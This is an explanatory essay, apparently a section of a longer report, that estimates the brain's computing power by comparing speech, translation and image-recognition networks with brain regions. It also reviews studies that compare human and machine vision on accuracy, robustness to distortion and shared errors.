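- The neocortex: 300,000 × 300 million = 9 × 10¹³, which he rounded to 10¹⁴.

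This estimate matches Kurzweil's figure from hearing, but it depends on his theory that the cortex has pattern recognisers, which is far from settled. No machine had taken over the job of an identified pattern recogniser. Moravec's estimate does not depend in this way on any theory of the retina.

### Drexler's comparison with a petaflop machine

Drexler wanted to know whether a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or one petaflop per second, could do as much as a human brain. A laboratory could buy roughly that much computing for $150,000 in 2017. He compares two fractions. One is the fraction of the machine that a task would occupy at human speed. The other is the fraction of the brain's activity that the same task would need:

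R = fraction of the brain ÷ fraction of the machine

Suppose a task takes a thousandth of the brain's capacity and a millionth of the petaflop machine's. The brain could do 1,000 such tasks at once and the machine a million, so R is 1,000, meaning the machine has 1,000 times the brain's capacity. The choice of a petaflop machine doesn't affect the estimate, because dividing 10¹⁵ by R gives the same answer as dividing the task's FLOP/s by the share of the brain it uses. The method is therefore the ordinary functional estimate with g set to 1.

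To measure the brain's side, Drexler introduces "immediate neural activity", an informal measure of the activity the brain could apply to tasks at a given moment. It leaves out the formation of long-term memories, because people learn as they go while most software learns beforehand. The measure has no unit, and no instrument can measure it directly. Drexler estimates it from the volume of cortex that seems relevant to a task, then takes a fraction of that.

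Drexler considers using volume cautious. Brain scans work because tissue becomes more active when a task needs it, so a busy region's share of the brain's activity should exceed its share of the volume. A larger share would lower the estimate for the whole brain and make the machine look better in comparison. Counting neurons has the opposite effect. Outside the cerebellum, tissue with 1 per cent of the brain's mass has only about 0.2 per cent of its neurons, and using that figure would multiply his totals by between four and five.

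Drexler argues that his method avoids having to equate a synapse's firing with a logical operation, because it compares machine capacity with machine capacity and neural activity with neural activity. He divides a count of operations by the machine's rated speed, which programs seldom reach. The method therefore leaves out limits such as memory speed, although he says it takes rough account of them. It would do so if he had measured how much of a real machine each task kept busy. If a speech recogniser kept the chips only 20 per cent busy, the machine could handle a fifth as many streams of speech as his calculation implies.

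### Deep Speech 2

Deep Speech 2 is a neural network that the Chinese company Baidu built in 2015 to turn recorded English or Mandarin directly into text. Drexler's estimate runs as follows:

- The machine: 10⁹ FLOP/s for one stream of live speech, a millionth of a petaflop.
- The brain: the cortex for hearing and word meaning is probably more than 1 per cent of the brain. If transcription needs the equivalent of a tenth of that, the share is 0.1 per cent.
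- The result: R = 10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 1,000, which puts the whole brain at 10¹² FLOP/s.

Dario Amodei, the first-named author of the Deep Speech 2 paper and an adviser on Carlsmith's project, suggested a similar estimate to Carlsmith.

The billion is probably too low, judging by Drexler's own figures. He estimates that training such a network takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Baidu trained the English version on about 12,000 hours of speech, or 43 million seconds, and went through it 20 times. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network, so dividing 10¹⁹ by 43 million × 20 × 3 gives about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP for each second of speech. Drexler warns that he rounds "vigorously", and a factor of four is small for this subject, but it would raise the total to 4 × 10¹².

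Drexler's claim that Deep Speech 2 "can approach or exceed human accuracy" holds for some kinds of recording, but the network fell well short of people when there was background noise, as there is in a street or a restaurant. Amodei and colleagues compared it with people paid online to transcribe the same recordings. On news articles read aloud in quiet conditions, the network got 3.6 per cent of words wrong and the people 5.0 per cent. With real background noise, the network's error rate was about 22 per cent and the people's about 12. The network also did worse than people on volunteers' recordings of American and Canadian speakers, and about equally well on Indian accents. Baidu's Mandarin system slightly beat a committee of five people, but the test used short spoken queries, which give a listener little context.

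Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, gives some idea of how much more computing it would take to close the gap. Its developers found that it approached human accuracy and robustness across varied recordings. The largest version has about 1.5 billion weights. Most of the arithmetic is in the part that analyses the sound, which applies some 630 million weights at 50 positions for each second of audio. The whole network uses roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up with speech, which is 80 times Drexler's figure. If speech recognition takes 0.1 per cent of the brain's computing power, the whole brain would come to roughly 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

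A g of 80 could easily be too high. Whisper handles nearly a hundred languages, so it uses part of its computing for abilities that no human listener has, and its developers did not look for the smallest network that would work. The figure could also be too low, because people use the context of a conversation in ways that a transcription program can't.

Drexler's conclusion is more robust than his estimate. He argues that the brain could need more than a petaflop only if transcription used an implausibly small part of it. If transcription takes 10⁹ FLOP/s, that part would have to be less than one millionth of the brain, equivalent to 86,000 neurons, and it is hard to believe that a listener follows speech with so few. If transcription takes as much computation as Whisper uses, the limit rises to the equivalent of about seven million neurons. That still seems low for something that engages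 so much of the auditory and language cortex, but it is no longer absurd. Drexler's machine would then have about 12 times the brain's capacity instead of 1,000 times, and another error of that size could reverse the result.

### Google's translation system

For translation, Drexler uses the neural network that Google introduced in 2016:

- The machine: 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, or a ten-thousandth of a petaflop.
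- The brain: perhaps as much as 1 per cent of immediate neural activity, for vocabulary, syntax and idiom "but not broader understanding".
- The result: R = 10⁻² ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 100, which puts the whole brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

One sentence per second is faster than people translate. With 20-word sentences, it is 1,200 words per minute, about eight times the speed of ordinary speech. An interpreter who keeps up with a speaker takes about eight seconds per sentence. At that pace, the network would need only about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and the estimate for the whole brain would fall to about 10¹² FLOP/s. People who translate in writing are much slower still, but they also spend time checking and revising, which the network doesn't do.

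Accounting for the network's quality moves the estimate the other way. Wu and colleagues (2016), who built the network, asked bilingual people to score translations of single sentences from 0 to 6. From English into Spanish, the network averaged 5.43 and human translators averaged 5.50. From Chinese into English, the averages were 4.26 and 4.64. Drexler writes only that the system had "reportedly approached human quality", which is fair for translation into Spanish but generous for translation from Chinese.

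Scoring one sentence at a time also favours the machine, because a translator's choices have to fit together across a whole text. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested this with a later Chinese-to-English system, for which Microsoft had claimed parity with people. Professional translators showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged isolated sentences for accuracy, but they preferred the human translations when they judged whole documents.

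There is no obvious way to turn half a point on a six-point scale into a performance multiplier. Improving the last few per cent of sentences might require a slightly larger network, or one that knows much more about the world. Drexler tries to avoid needing that knowledge by excluding broader understanding from the brain's share. But human translators use their understanding to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word, so they would presumably translate worse without it. If matching a good translator takes ten times as much computing, that roughly cancels the correction for speed and the total is again about 10¹³. If it takes a thousand times as much, the total is about 10¹⁵ and Drexler's machine no longer has an advantage.

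## What do image-recognition networks imply when set against the visual cortex?

Drexler had to guess which parts of the cortex transcribe speech or translate, and how big those parts are. Neuroscientists know the anatomy of vision better, since they can locate the visual cortex and have counted the neurons in parts of it. Recognising objects is also a fairer test than mental arithmetic, because spotting food and predators helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection probably made the brain efficient at it.

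Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving includes an estimate based on image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows. Dario Amodei suggested the comparison, partly inspired by Drexler. Neuroscience gives it some support, since the patterns these networks learn partly predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to pictures.

### The arithmetic in one picture

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, typically 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. In a convolutional network like the salamander one, the first layer's filters pick out edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer scores every category the network was trained to recognise. The usual test, ImageNet, has 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog.

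A classifier does the same arithmetic for every picture, so we can count the operations in a forward pass exactly. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, list the layer sizes of a small network called EfficientNet-B0. Its first layer has 32 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels, and they move two pixels at a time, which gives 112 × 112 positions:

- One filter at one position: 3 × 3 pixels × 3 colours = 27 multiplications, and about as many additions.
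- All the filters at one position: 27 × 32 = 864.
- The whole layer: 864 × 112 × 112 = 10.8 million.

The complete network takes 390 million, so the first layer accounts for less than 3 per cent of the work.

These are counts of multiply-adds, each a multiplication followed by an addition. Vision researchers often call a multiply-add one FLOP. Tan and Le did so, according to a footnote in *EfficientDet* (Tan, Pang and Le, 2019). If multiplications and additions count separately, as they did for the retina networks, the layer takes 21.7 million FLOP. For a larger network, EfficientNet-B2, Carlsmith uses the published figure of one billion, but his method for the retina would give two billion. A factor of two hardly matters here, so the sums below use the published counts.

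Doubling the number of layers doubles the arithmetic, while doubling the number of filters in every layer, or both the picture's height and width, quadruples it. In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), increasing the picture size for ViT-G/14, a very large network, from 224 to 384 pixels on a side gives 2.94 times as many pixels and takes 2.96 times as many FLOP.

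The classifier's operation count includes every multiplication by zero, whereas a synapse-based estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a signal crosses it. Carlsmith cites Cerebras, a chip maker, which says that 50 to 98 per cent of multiplications on ordinary hardware are wasted because they are by zero. Leaving them out would divide the classifier's figure by between two and 50. Carlsmith mentions this adjustment but does not apply it.

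### How many neurons does the visual cortex have?

The 1995 figure for V1, the first visual area, is 140 million neurons in each hemisphere, or 280 million in all. Carlsmith suspects it is too low, possibly by a factor of ten, because of more recent counts in chimpanzees.

*Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports similar totals from three counts of V1 in both hemispheres of one chimpanzee. Two of the counts used versions of a method that breaks down the tissue and counts the cells, and the third sampled brain slices under a microscope. Carlsmith takes a figure of 675 million neurons from this work. Collins and colleagues (2016) found 737 million in a single hemisphere of a chimpanzee's V1, which implies about 1.5 billion in both. The human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the chimpanzee's, so if V1 grew in proportion,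 human V1 would have between one and three billion neurons.

An estimate from human measurements falls between the old figure and the chimpanzee-based ones. *Mammals Achieve Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* uses a surface area of 1,470 square millimetres, a depth of 2.5 millimetres and a density of 150,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Multiplying these gives 550 million neurons, or 1.1 billion if the area is for one hemisphere.

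Carlsmith allows for all of this with a range of 300 million to three billion neurons, or 0.3 to 3 per cent of the brain's total. He found no good count for the visual cortex as a whole, so he uses one to ten billion, or 1 to 10 per cent, which he calls "just a ballpark". The top of that range seemed high to him because it is more than half of the 16 billion neurons in the whole cortex, although the neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that roughly half of the brain's hardware processes vision.

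The bottom of the range looks less plausible. Carlsmith's notes for Open Philanthropy give an estimate, extrapolated from chimpanzees, of about 1.6 billion neurons in V2, the area next to V1. Adding the one to three billion in V1 gives about three to five billion, before counting the rest of the visual cortex. If the visual cortex has at least 3 per cent of the brain's neurons, rather than at least 1 per cent, the highest totals in two of Carlsmith's three cases fall by a factor of three.

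### Carlsmith's three cases

EfficientNet-B2 has the right label among its five best guesses for 94.9 per cent of ImageNet pictures. One practised human labeller did equally well, though whether that makes the network human-level is another matter. People can recognise about ten pictures per second when they don't have to choose labels, so Carlsmith runs the network at that rate:

10⁹ FLOP per picture × 10 pictures per second = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

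To scale up to the whole brain, he needs the task share, s, and the performance multiplier, g. He estimates s by taking the visual cortex's share of the brain's neurons and then guessing how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to classifying images.

| Case | Part of the visual cortex's capacity used | Share of the brain, s | Multiplier, g | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
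| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3%, or 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Each value of g has a different justification. The 10 allows for a finer picture, because the eye's million ganglion cells send the brain about seven times as many values as the network receives. The 100 is roughly the extra computing in BiT-L, a larger classifier that performs better on photographs unlike those it was trained on. BiT-L is a version of ResNet-152 with every layer four times as wide, so it needs about 16 times ResNet-152's 11 billion operations, or 176 billion. That is nearer 200 times EfficientNet-B2's total than 100 times. The 1,000 adds another factor of ten for whatever BiT-L still lacks, and Carlsmith says he more or less pulled it "out of thin air".

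### Which inputs drive the result?

Only the network's arithmetic and its test score are well measured. The rate of ten pictures per second comes from experiments on people, and the neuron counts come from anatomy, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten. Carlsmith made up the values for the multiplier and for the share of the visual cortex's capacity that classification uses.

The table below starts from one version of his middle case, in which the visual cortex has 3 per cent of the brain's neurons, classification uses 1 per cent of its capacity, and g is 100. That gives 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each row changes one input from that case.

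| Input | Range | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per picture | 1 to 2 billion | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ to 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2 times |
| Pictures per second | 10 to 77 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ to 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 8 times |
| Visual cortex's share of neurons | 10% to 1% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10 times |
| Part of its capacity used | 10% to 0.3% | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 33 times |
| Multiplier, g | 10 to 1,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 100 times |

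The figure of 77 pictures per second comes from an experiment in which people did better than chance with pictures shown for 13 milliseconds each. Carlsmith thinks "better than chance" is too low a standard, and ten per second seems fairer.

The two invented inputs together account for a factor of about 3,300 in the uncertainty, and the neuron count for a factor of only ten, so an exact neuron count for the visual cortex would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Carlsmith's notes contain one rough attempt to base the capacity figure on recordings from V1, which suggests at least 7 per cent of that area instead of the 1 per cent in his high case. Using 7 per cent would lower the high case to between about 5 × 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁶.

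His cases also pair a large share with a small multiplier and a small share with a large one, which makes the full range as wide as the inputs allow. Someone who thought that classification used a tenth of the visual cortex, but that full human performance needed 1,000 times the computing, would get 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, the same as the middle case.

### Finding objects instead of naming pictures

An image classifier labels a picture as a whole, while an object detector finds each object, draws a box round it and labels it, which is closer to what people do when they look at a room. EfficientDet-D7, a leading detector when Carlsmith wrote, takes 325 billion operations per picture, about 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Using the detector instead of the classifier in his middle case would raise the total from between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸.

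Most of that 300-fold increase comes from larger pictures and the pursuit of higher accuracy, not from the change of task. D7 works on pictures of 1,536 × 1,536 pixels, 47 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 picture. The smallest detector in the same family, D0, works on pictures of 512 × 512 pixels and needs only 2.5 billion operations. Tan and colleagues built D0 around the classifier EfficientNet-B0, which alone would take about two billion operations on a picture of this size, so finding and boxing the objects adds only about half a billion. D0 scores 34.6 out of 100 on a standard detection test, compared with 53.7 for D7.

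Carlsmith's other inputs should change along with the network. D7 receives more pixels than the eye has ganglion cells, so it doesn't need the extra factor of ten for higher resolution. Detection presumably also uses more of the visual cortex than classification does, which would raise s and lower the total. With g at 10 and s between 0.1 and 1 per cent, D7 gives 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶, only a few times the original middle case. But these values of g and s are no better supported than Carlsmith's, and nobody has settled what human-level detection would mean.

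### The same sum with networks from 2025 and 2026

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of vision networks that Meta trained to imitate a larger one with about seven billion weights. *FOVI* (2026) gives the computing that two of them need, along with their ImageNet scores. The larger, ViT-H+, takes 172 billion operations per picture and gets 87.1 per cent of pictures right with its first guess, compared with 80.1 per cent for EfficientNet-B2. With g set to 1 and Carlsmith's middle values for s, the sum is:

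- The machine: 1.72 × 10¹¹ × 10 pictures per second = 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s.
- The brain: 1.7 × 10¹² ÷ between 0.01% and 0.1% = 1.7 × 10¹⁵ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The result is close to Carlsmith's middle case but doesn't confirm it, because his multiplier of 100 came from BiT-L, and ViT-H+ happens to need almost exactly as much arithmetic. If seeing as well as a person takes ten times as much computing as ViT-H+ uses, the total rises to between 1.7 × 10¹⁶ and 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

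The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of network when g is 1 and s is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent.

| Network | Billion operations per picture | Right first guess on ImageNet | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 (2019) | 1.0 | 80.1% | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| DINOv3 ViT-S+ (2025) | 6.2 | 79.4% | 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| ViT-H+ with eye-like sampling (2026) | 58 | 84.4% | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁵ |
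| DINOv3 ViT-H+ (2025) | 172 | 87.1% | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |

ViT-S+ is six years newer than EfficientNet-B2 and slightly less accurate on this test, yet it uses six times as much computing. Tan and Le designed EfficientNet to achieve high ImageNet accuracy with little arithmetic. The DINOv3 networks, which include ViT-S+, are general-purpose and are strongest on tasks that need an answer for every part of a picture, such as outlining objects. They probably cover more of what the visual cortex does, and if so, an estimate based on them should use a larger s.

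The network with eye-like sampling takes many samples near the centre of the picture and few towards the edges. It receives 3,976 pixels, a thirteenth of the usual number, and needs a third of the usual computing, but loses less than three percentage points of accuracy. This casts doubt on Carlsmith's factor of ten for a finer picture. The eye's ganglion cells are also crowded towards the centre of gaze, so comparing their number with the number of pixels in an evenly sampled picture is a poor way to estimate the extra computing required.

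### Zarncke's estimate

Gunnar Zarncke made a similar estimate in an online post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*. He compared V1 with CoAtNet-7, a very accurate classifier that takes 2.6 trillion FLOP per picture:

- The machine: 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP × 10 pictures per second = 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- The scaling factor: 86 billion neurons ÷ 280 million in V1 = 307.
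- The brain: 2.6 × 10¹³ × 307 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Zarncke's total falls within Carlsmith's middle range, although the two made very different assumptions. Zarncke's network needs 2,600 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2, but he assumes it does all of V1's work (g = 1). If it did only 1 per cent of that work, as in Carlsmith's high case, the total would be 8 × 10¹⁷. Zarncke also uses the old count of V1's neurons. With one to three billion neurons, his total would fall to between about 7 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁵.

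He chose V1 alone to be conservative, leaving out abilities that the network certainly lacks. But V1 is only the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and recognising an object also takes several later areas. Comparing a complete classifier with V1 therefore matches the network to too little tissue, which raises the estimate. Amodei made the same choice for Carlsmith and also regarded it as conservative, which is right if the aim is to avoid underestimating the total.

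Other omissions make Zarncke's total too low. The network takes a still picture of 512 × 512 pixels as input, while the eye has about 120 million rods. The network also does not combine glimpses from successive eye movements, build a three-dimensional model of the scene or track motion. Zarncke realised this only after collecting most of his figures, and concluded that his starting assumption, that a program already covered a whole brain region, "doesn't hold up".

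He also made an estimate based on training compute, spreading CoAtNet-7's 2 × 10²³ FLOP over 18 years of life and scaling up from V1 in the same way. He gives 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but his inputs come to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Comparing energy

An earlier comparison of networks with the visual cortex used watts instead of FLOP. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, recorded from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, while macaques looked at 1,960 pictures. Each picture showed an object from one of seven categories, such as cars, faces or fruit, at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated background. They tested how easily a simple program could work out the category from the recorded activity and from the internal values of several networks. After they matched the number of signals and the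 amount of noise, the best network did about as well as the neurons.

In a supporting calculation, they compared the energy used:

- The machine: a graphics processor draws 200 to 350 watts under load.
- The animal: the human brain uses about 20 watts. The macaque's brain is less than a tenth of the size, and its ventral stream, the chain of areas from V1 to inferior temporal cortex, is at most a quarter of that. One-fortieth of 20 watts is 0.5 watts.
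- The ratio: 200 to 350 watts ÷ 0.5 watts = 400 to 700.

The calculation assumes that the macaque's brain uses as much power for its size as a person's, and that the visual areas use no more than their share while the animal is looking at something. It also assumes that the network does the ventral stream's whole job, although people, at least, still seemed to be better than the network at the task. The processor handled 128 pictures in 8.4 seconds, or about 15 per second, which is similar to the ten per second that Carlsmith and Zarncke assume.

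Zarncke's post allows the same comparison for V1. At two trillion FLOP/s per watt, CoAtNet-7 would need 13 watts to process ten pictures per second, about 70 times the 0.18 watts he estimates for V1. CoAtNet-7 does far more arithmetic than the networks of 2014 did. Neither ratio measures the brain's computing power, because a more efficient chip would shrink both without any change in the network or the brain.

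### What would it take to exceed 10¹⁷?

Carlsmith holds all these estimates "very lightly", even more lightly than his synapse-based range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. To get a total well above 10¹⁷, he has to suppose that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computing that a network covering about 1 per cent of V1 would need. He finds this assumption extreme enough to be weak evidence that the synapse-based range is not far too low.

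The table gives the multiplier at which the total reaches 10¹⁷ for several values of s. The last column uses ViT-H+ instead of EfficientNet-B2.

| Share of the brain, s | g needed, from EfficientNet-B2 | g needed, from ViT-H+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 580 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 58 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 6 |
| 0.003% | 300 | 2 |

If the share s is 0.1 per cent or more, human-level recognition would have to take at least 10,000 times EfficientNet-B2's computing. That is hard to believe, because EfficientNet-B2 already matches a practised labeller on ImageNet. With smaller shares, the inference is less secure than it looked in 2020. A multiplier of 1,000 is only about six times the ratio of ViT-H+'s computing to EfficientNet-B2's, and ViT-H+ may still fall short of human vision. But ViT-H+'s designers were not trying to minimise arithmetic, so its 172 billion operations may be far more than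 its performance requires.

The inference can also put only an upper bound on the brain's computing power. If EfficientNet-B2 needed no multiplier and did a task that took up 1 per cent of the brain, the total would be 10¹² FLOP/s, and the calculation doesn't rule that out.

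## When does a machine perform the same task as a brain region?

Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving uses values of g from 10 to 1,000, which are mostly guesses. Choosing g less arbitrarily requires a standard for "the same task, equally well" and some measure of how far the machine falls short of it.

### How alike do they have to be?

Researchers compare machines with human vision by at least four standards, listed here from the loosest to the strictest:

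- Equal score on one test: the machine gets as many answers right as people do on one fixed set of pictures.
- Equal scores across conditions: it also does as well as people in poor light, from odd angles, with unfamiliar examples and in any other circumstances the brain copes with.
- The same errors: it fails on the pictures that people fail on, and makes the same wrong guesses.
- The same internal responses: its intermediate values match the activity of neurons at each stage.

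An estimate of computing power requires the machine to match human scores across conditions. Carlsmith says that a human-level model doesn't have to make the same sorts of mistakes as people, because what matters is "high-level task performance". The estimate is meant to give an amount of computing that is enough for the job, and a machine may do the job just as well even if it mixes up different dog breeds than people do.

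A stricter standard can also require computing that the task doesn't need. Networks that predict the retina's spikes use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec estimated for detecting edges and movement, partly because they have to match the timing of each cell's firing. Even a close match between a machine's internal activity and the brain's would not show that they work the same way. Cadieu and colleagues found that networks rivalled recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, but left open whether the two used similar mechanisms.

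An equal score on one test is too loose a standard for deciding that a machine performs the same task as a brain region. Suppose a classifier recognises cows mainly by the grass around them. It will score well on a test in which nearly every cow stands in a field, and it may need less computing than a system that can also recognise cows on a beach. An estimate of the brain's computing power based on that classifier would then be too low, because the brain can recognise cows in both places.

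Comparing a machine's errors with people's is still useful. If the machine matches people's score but fails on different pictures, it is probably relying on different cues, which may not work as well outside the test.

### Where ImageNet's human score comes from

Carlsmith's figure for human accuracy on ImageNet, 94.9 per cent, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, reports results for two people. Each labeller saw a photograph next to a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and chose five categories. An answer counted as right if any of the five matched the official label. Untrained people found this extremely difficult, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so both labellers practised first.

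| | First labeller | Second labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures | 500 | 100 |
| Test pictures | 1,500 | 258 |
| Errors | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| Errors by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same pictures | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Nearly half of the second labeller's errors came from overlooking the right category, so the test measured knowledge of the category list as well as eyesight. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the labelling tool, put it online and invited visitors to try to beat GoogLeNet.

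The labellers averaged about one picture per minute, and took several minutes over some breeds of dog, bird or monkey. Carlsmith pairs their accuracy with a rate of ten pictures per second, at which EfficientNet-B2 would need 10 billion FLOP/s. At one picture per minute, it would need about 17 million. The lower figure underrates the brain, because the labellers presumably spent most of each minute searching the list. But a rate of ten per second demands more of the network than people could do, since a person with a tenth of a second per picture would surely score well below 94.9 per cent.

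*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by Kaiming He and colleagues, reported the first network with an error rate below the first labeller's 5.1 per cent. They warned that this did not show that machines recognised objects better than people in general. By 2017 the winning error rate in the annual contest was 2.25 per cent, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers ended that part of the contest.

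*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), a more careful comparison, suggests that people lost their lead later than those numbers imply. It changed both the marking and the training. About a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label (a desk with a laptop on it, for example), so the study accepted any correct label. It allowed only one guess, because a program shown a turtle could use five guesses to name all five kinds of turtle on the list.

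Five of the researchers then trained for the test, using a 400-page guide they had written and advice from a dog-show judge. Each labelled 2,000 pictures over 28 days, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate person on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |
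| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| FixRes, the best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| EfficientNet-B8 | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |

All five people did about equally well on ImageNet and the newer ImageNetV2, while every network scored five to eight percentage points lower on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-B8, a much larger relative of Carlsmith's EfficientNet-B2, scored below four of the five people on ImageNet and below all five on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-B2 would therefore probably need a g above 1 even for ordinary photographs, if people can take as long as they like.

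Later networks reached about 97 per cent on ImageNet under similar marking, level with the best of the five people.

### Unfamiliar and distorted pictures

ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of everyday objects, taken from unusual angles and against unexpected backgrounds. Carlsmith cites Andrei Barbu and colleagues, who found in 2019 that networks performed 40 to 45 per cent worse on it than on other tests. The gap narrowed in 2020, when the large classifier BiT-L included the right label in its five best guesses for 80 per cent of the pictures.

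Networks can also misclassify adversarial images, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice. For example, a network may label an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Networks also badly misclassify some unaltered photographs. When Carlsmith wrote, researchers had not settled how far people have a similar weakness. It is hard to test people and networks equally, because an attacker can trace a network's calculations to find the most damaging change but cannot do this with a brain.

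Distorted pictures allow a more even test. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise meant to limit feedback from later stages of the visual system, because the networks had no such feedback. People then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair, so they didn't need to know breeds. The experiments included 82,880 trials and tested twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise.

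Networks beat people by more than five percentage points on undistorted pictures, but people did better on most of the distorted ones, often by a wide margin. With strong noise, the network ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on distorted pictures. A network then beat people on the distortion it was trained on but improved little on others. One that had learned to recognise pictures covered in scattered black and white dots did no better than chance on pictures with uniform grey noise, though the two distortions look much alike to a person.

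This gap in accuracy has largely closed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), a follow-up with 17 sets of altered pictures, the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy. However, some networks had been trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, including many blurred and noisy ones, so their training may have included similar distortions.

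In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds each picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models clearly beat the best person on three distortions and roughly equalled that person on the other three. People still beat every model on the most severe version of the distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

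Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best model separately for each condition, so no single network had to match people in all of them. The test also used only 16 categories. The result is still strong evidence against adding a large multiplier just because networks cope badly with distortion, though doing so was reasonable in 2018.

### Do networks make the same mistakes as people?

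Researchers measure shared mistakes with a score called error consistency. They count how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and subtract the agreement that would arise by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance.

The two ImageNet labellers, for example, both labelled 204 of the same pictures, and were both right or both wrong on 179 of them, or 87.7 per cent. Because each was usually right, they would have agreed in this way on 84.1 per cent by chance alone. Their error consistency is therefore (0.877 − 0.841) ÷ (1 − 0.841), or about 0.23. The same calculation for the first labeller and GoogLeNet gives about 0.30. By this measure, GoogLeNet's mistakes were at least as similar to the first labeller's as the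 second labeller's were.

That result rests on few errors, since the two people were both wrong on only five pictures. Clear photographs produce too few errors to reveal differences well. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review by Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos, reports that on harder pictures even the best of 52 networks agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with one another. In the 2025 experiment with new distortions, consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks.

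*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) regrouped the distorted pictures by how difficult people found them. On nearly undistorted pictures, the models were usually more accurate than people. With moderate distortion, several came close to giving the same wrong answers as people. But people agreed with one another about which pictures were hard far more than any model agreed with them.

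Machines therefore now match people's accuracy but still make different errors. This difference is acceptable for a compute estimate if the machine's methods keep working wherever people's do. Li and colleagues suspect that the best models use many cues at once, probably including the background, and that this is why their accuracy no longer collapses when a distortion removes one cue.

### The dispute over models of human vision

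Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether deep networks see as people do. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object to judging networks by how well they predict brain activity or human choices across large sets of natural pictures. Shape, texture and background tend to vary together in such pictures, so a network can predict the data well while relying on a different feature from the one people use. They want experiments that change one feature at a time, and argue that networks account for few of the findings from these.

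In one of several replies published with the article, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks can be used to state many different hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks doesn't rule out the approach. In another, James DiCarlo and colleagues wanted critics to propose rival models that can take any picture as input, and to test all the models on the same data.

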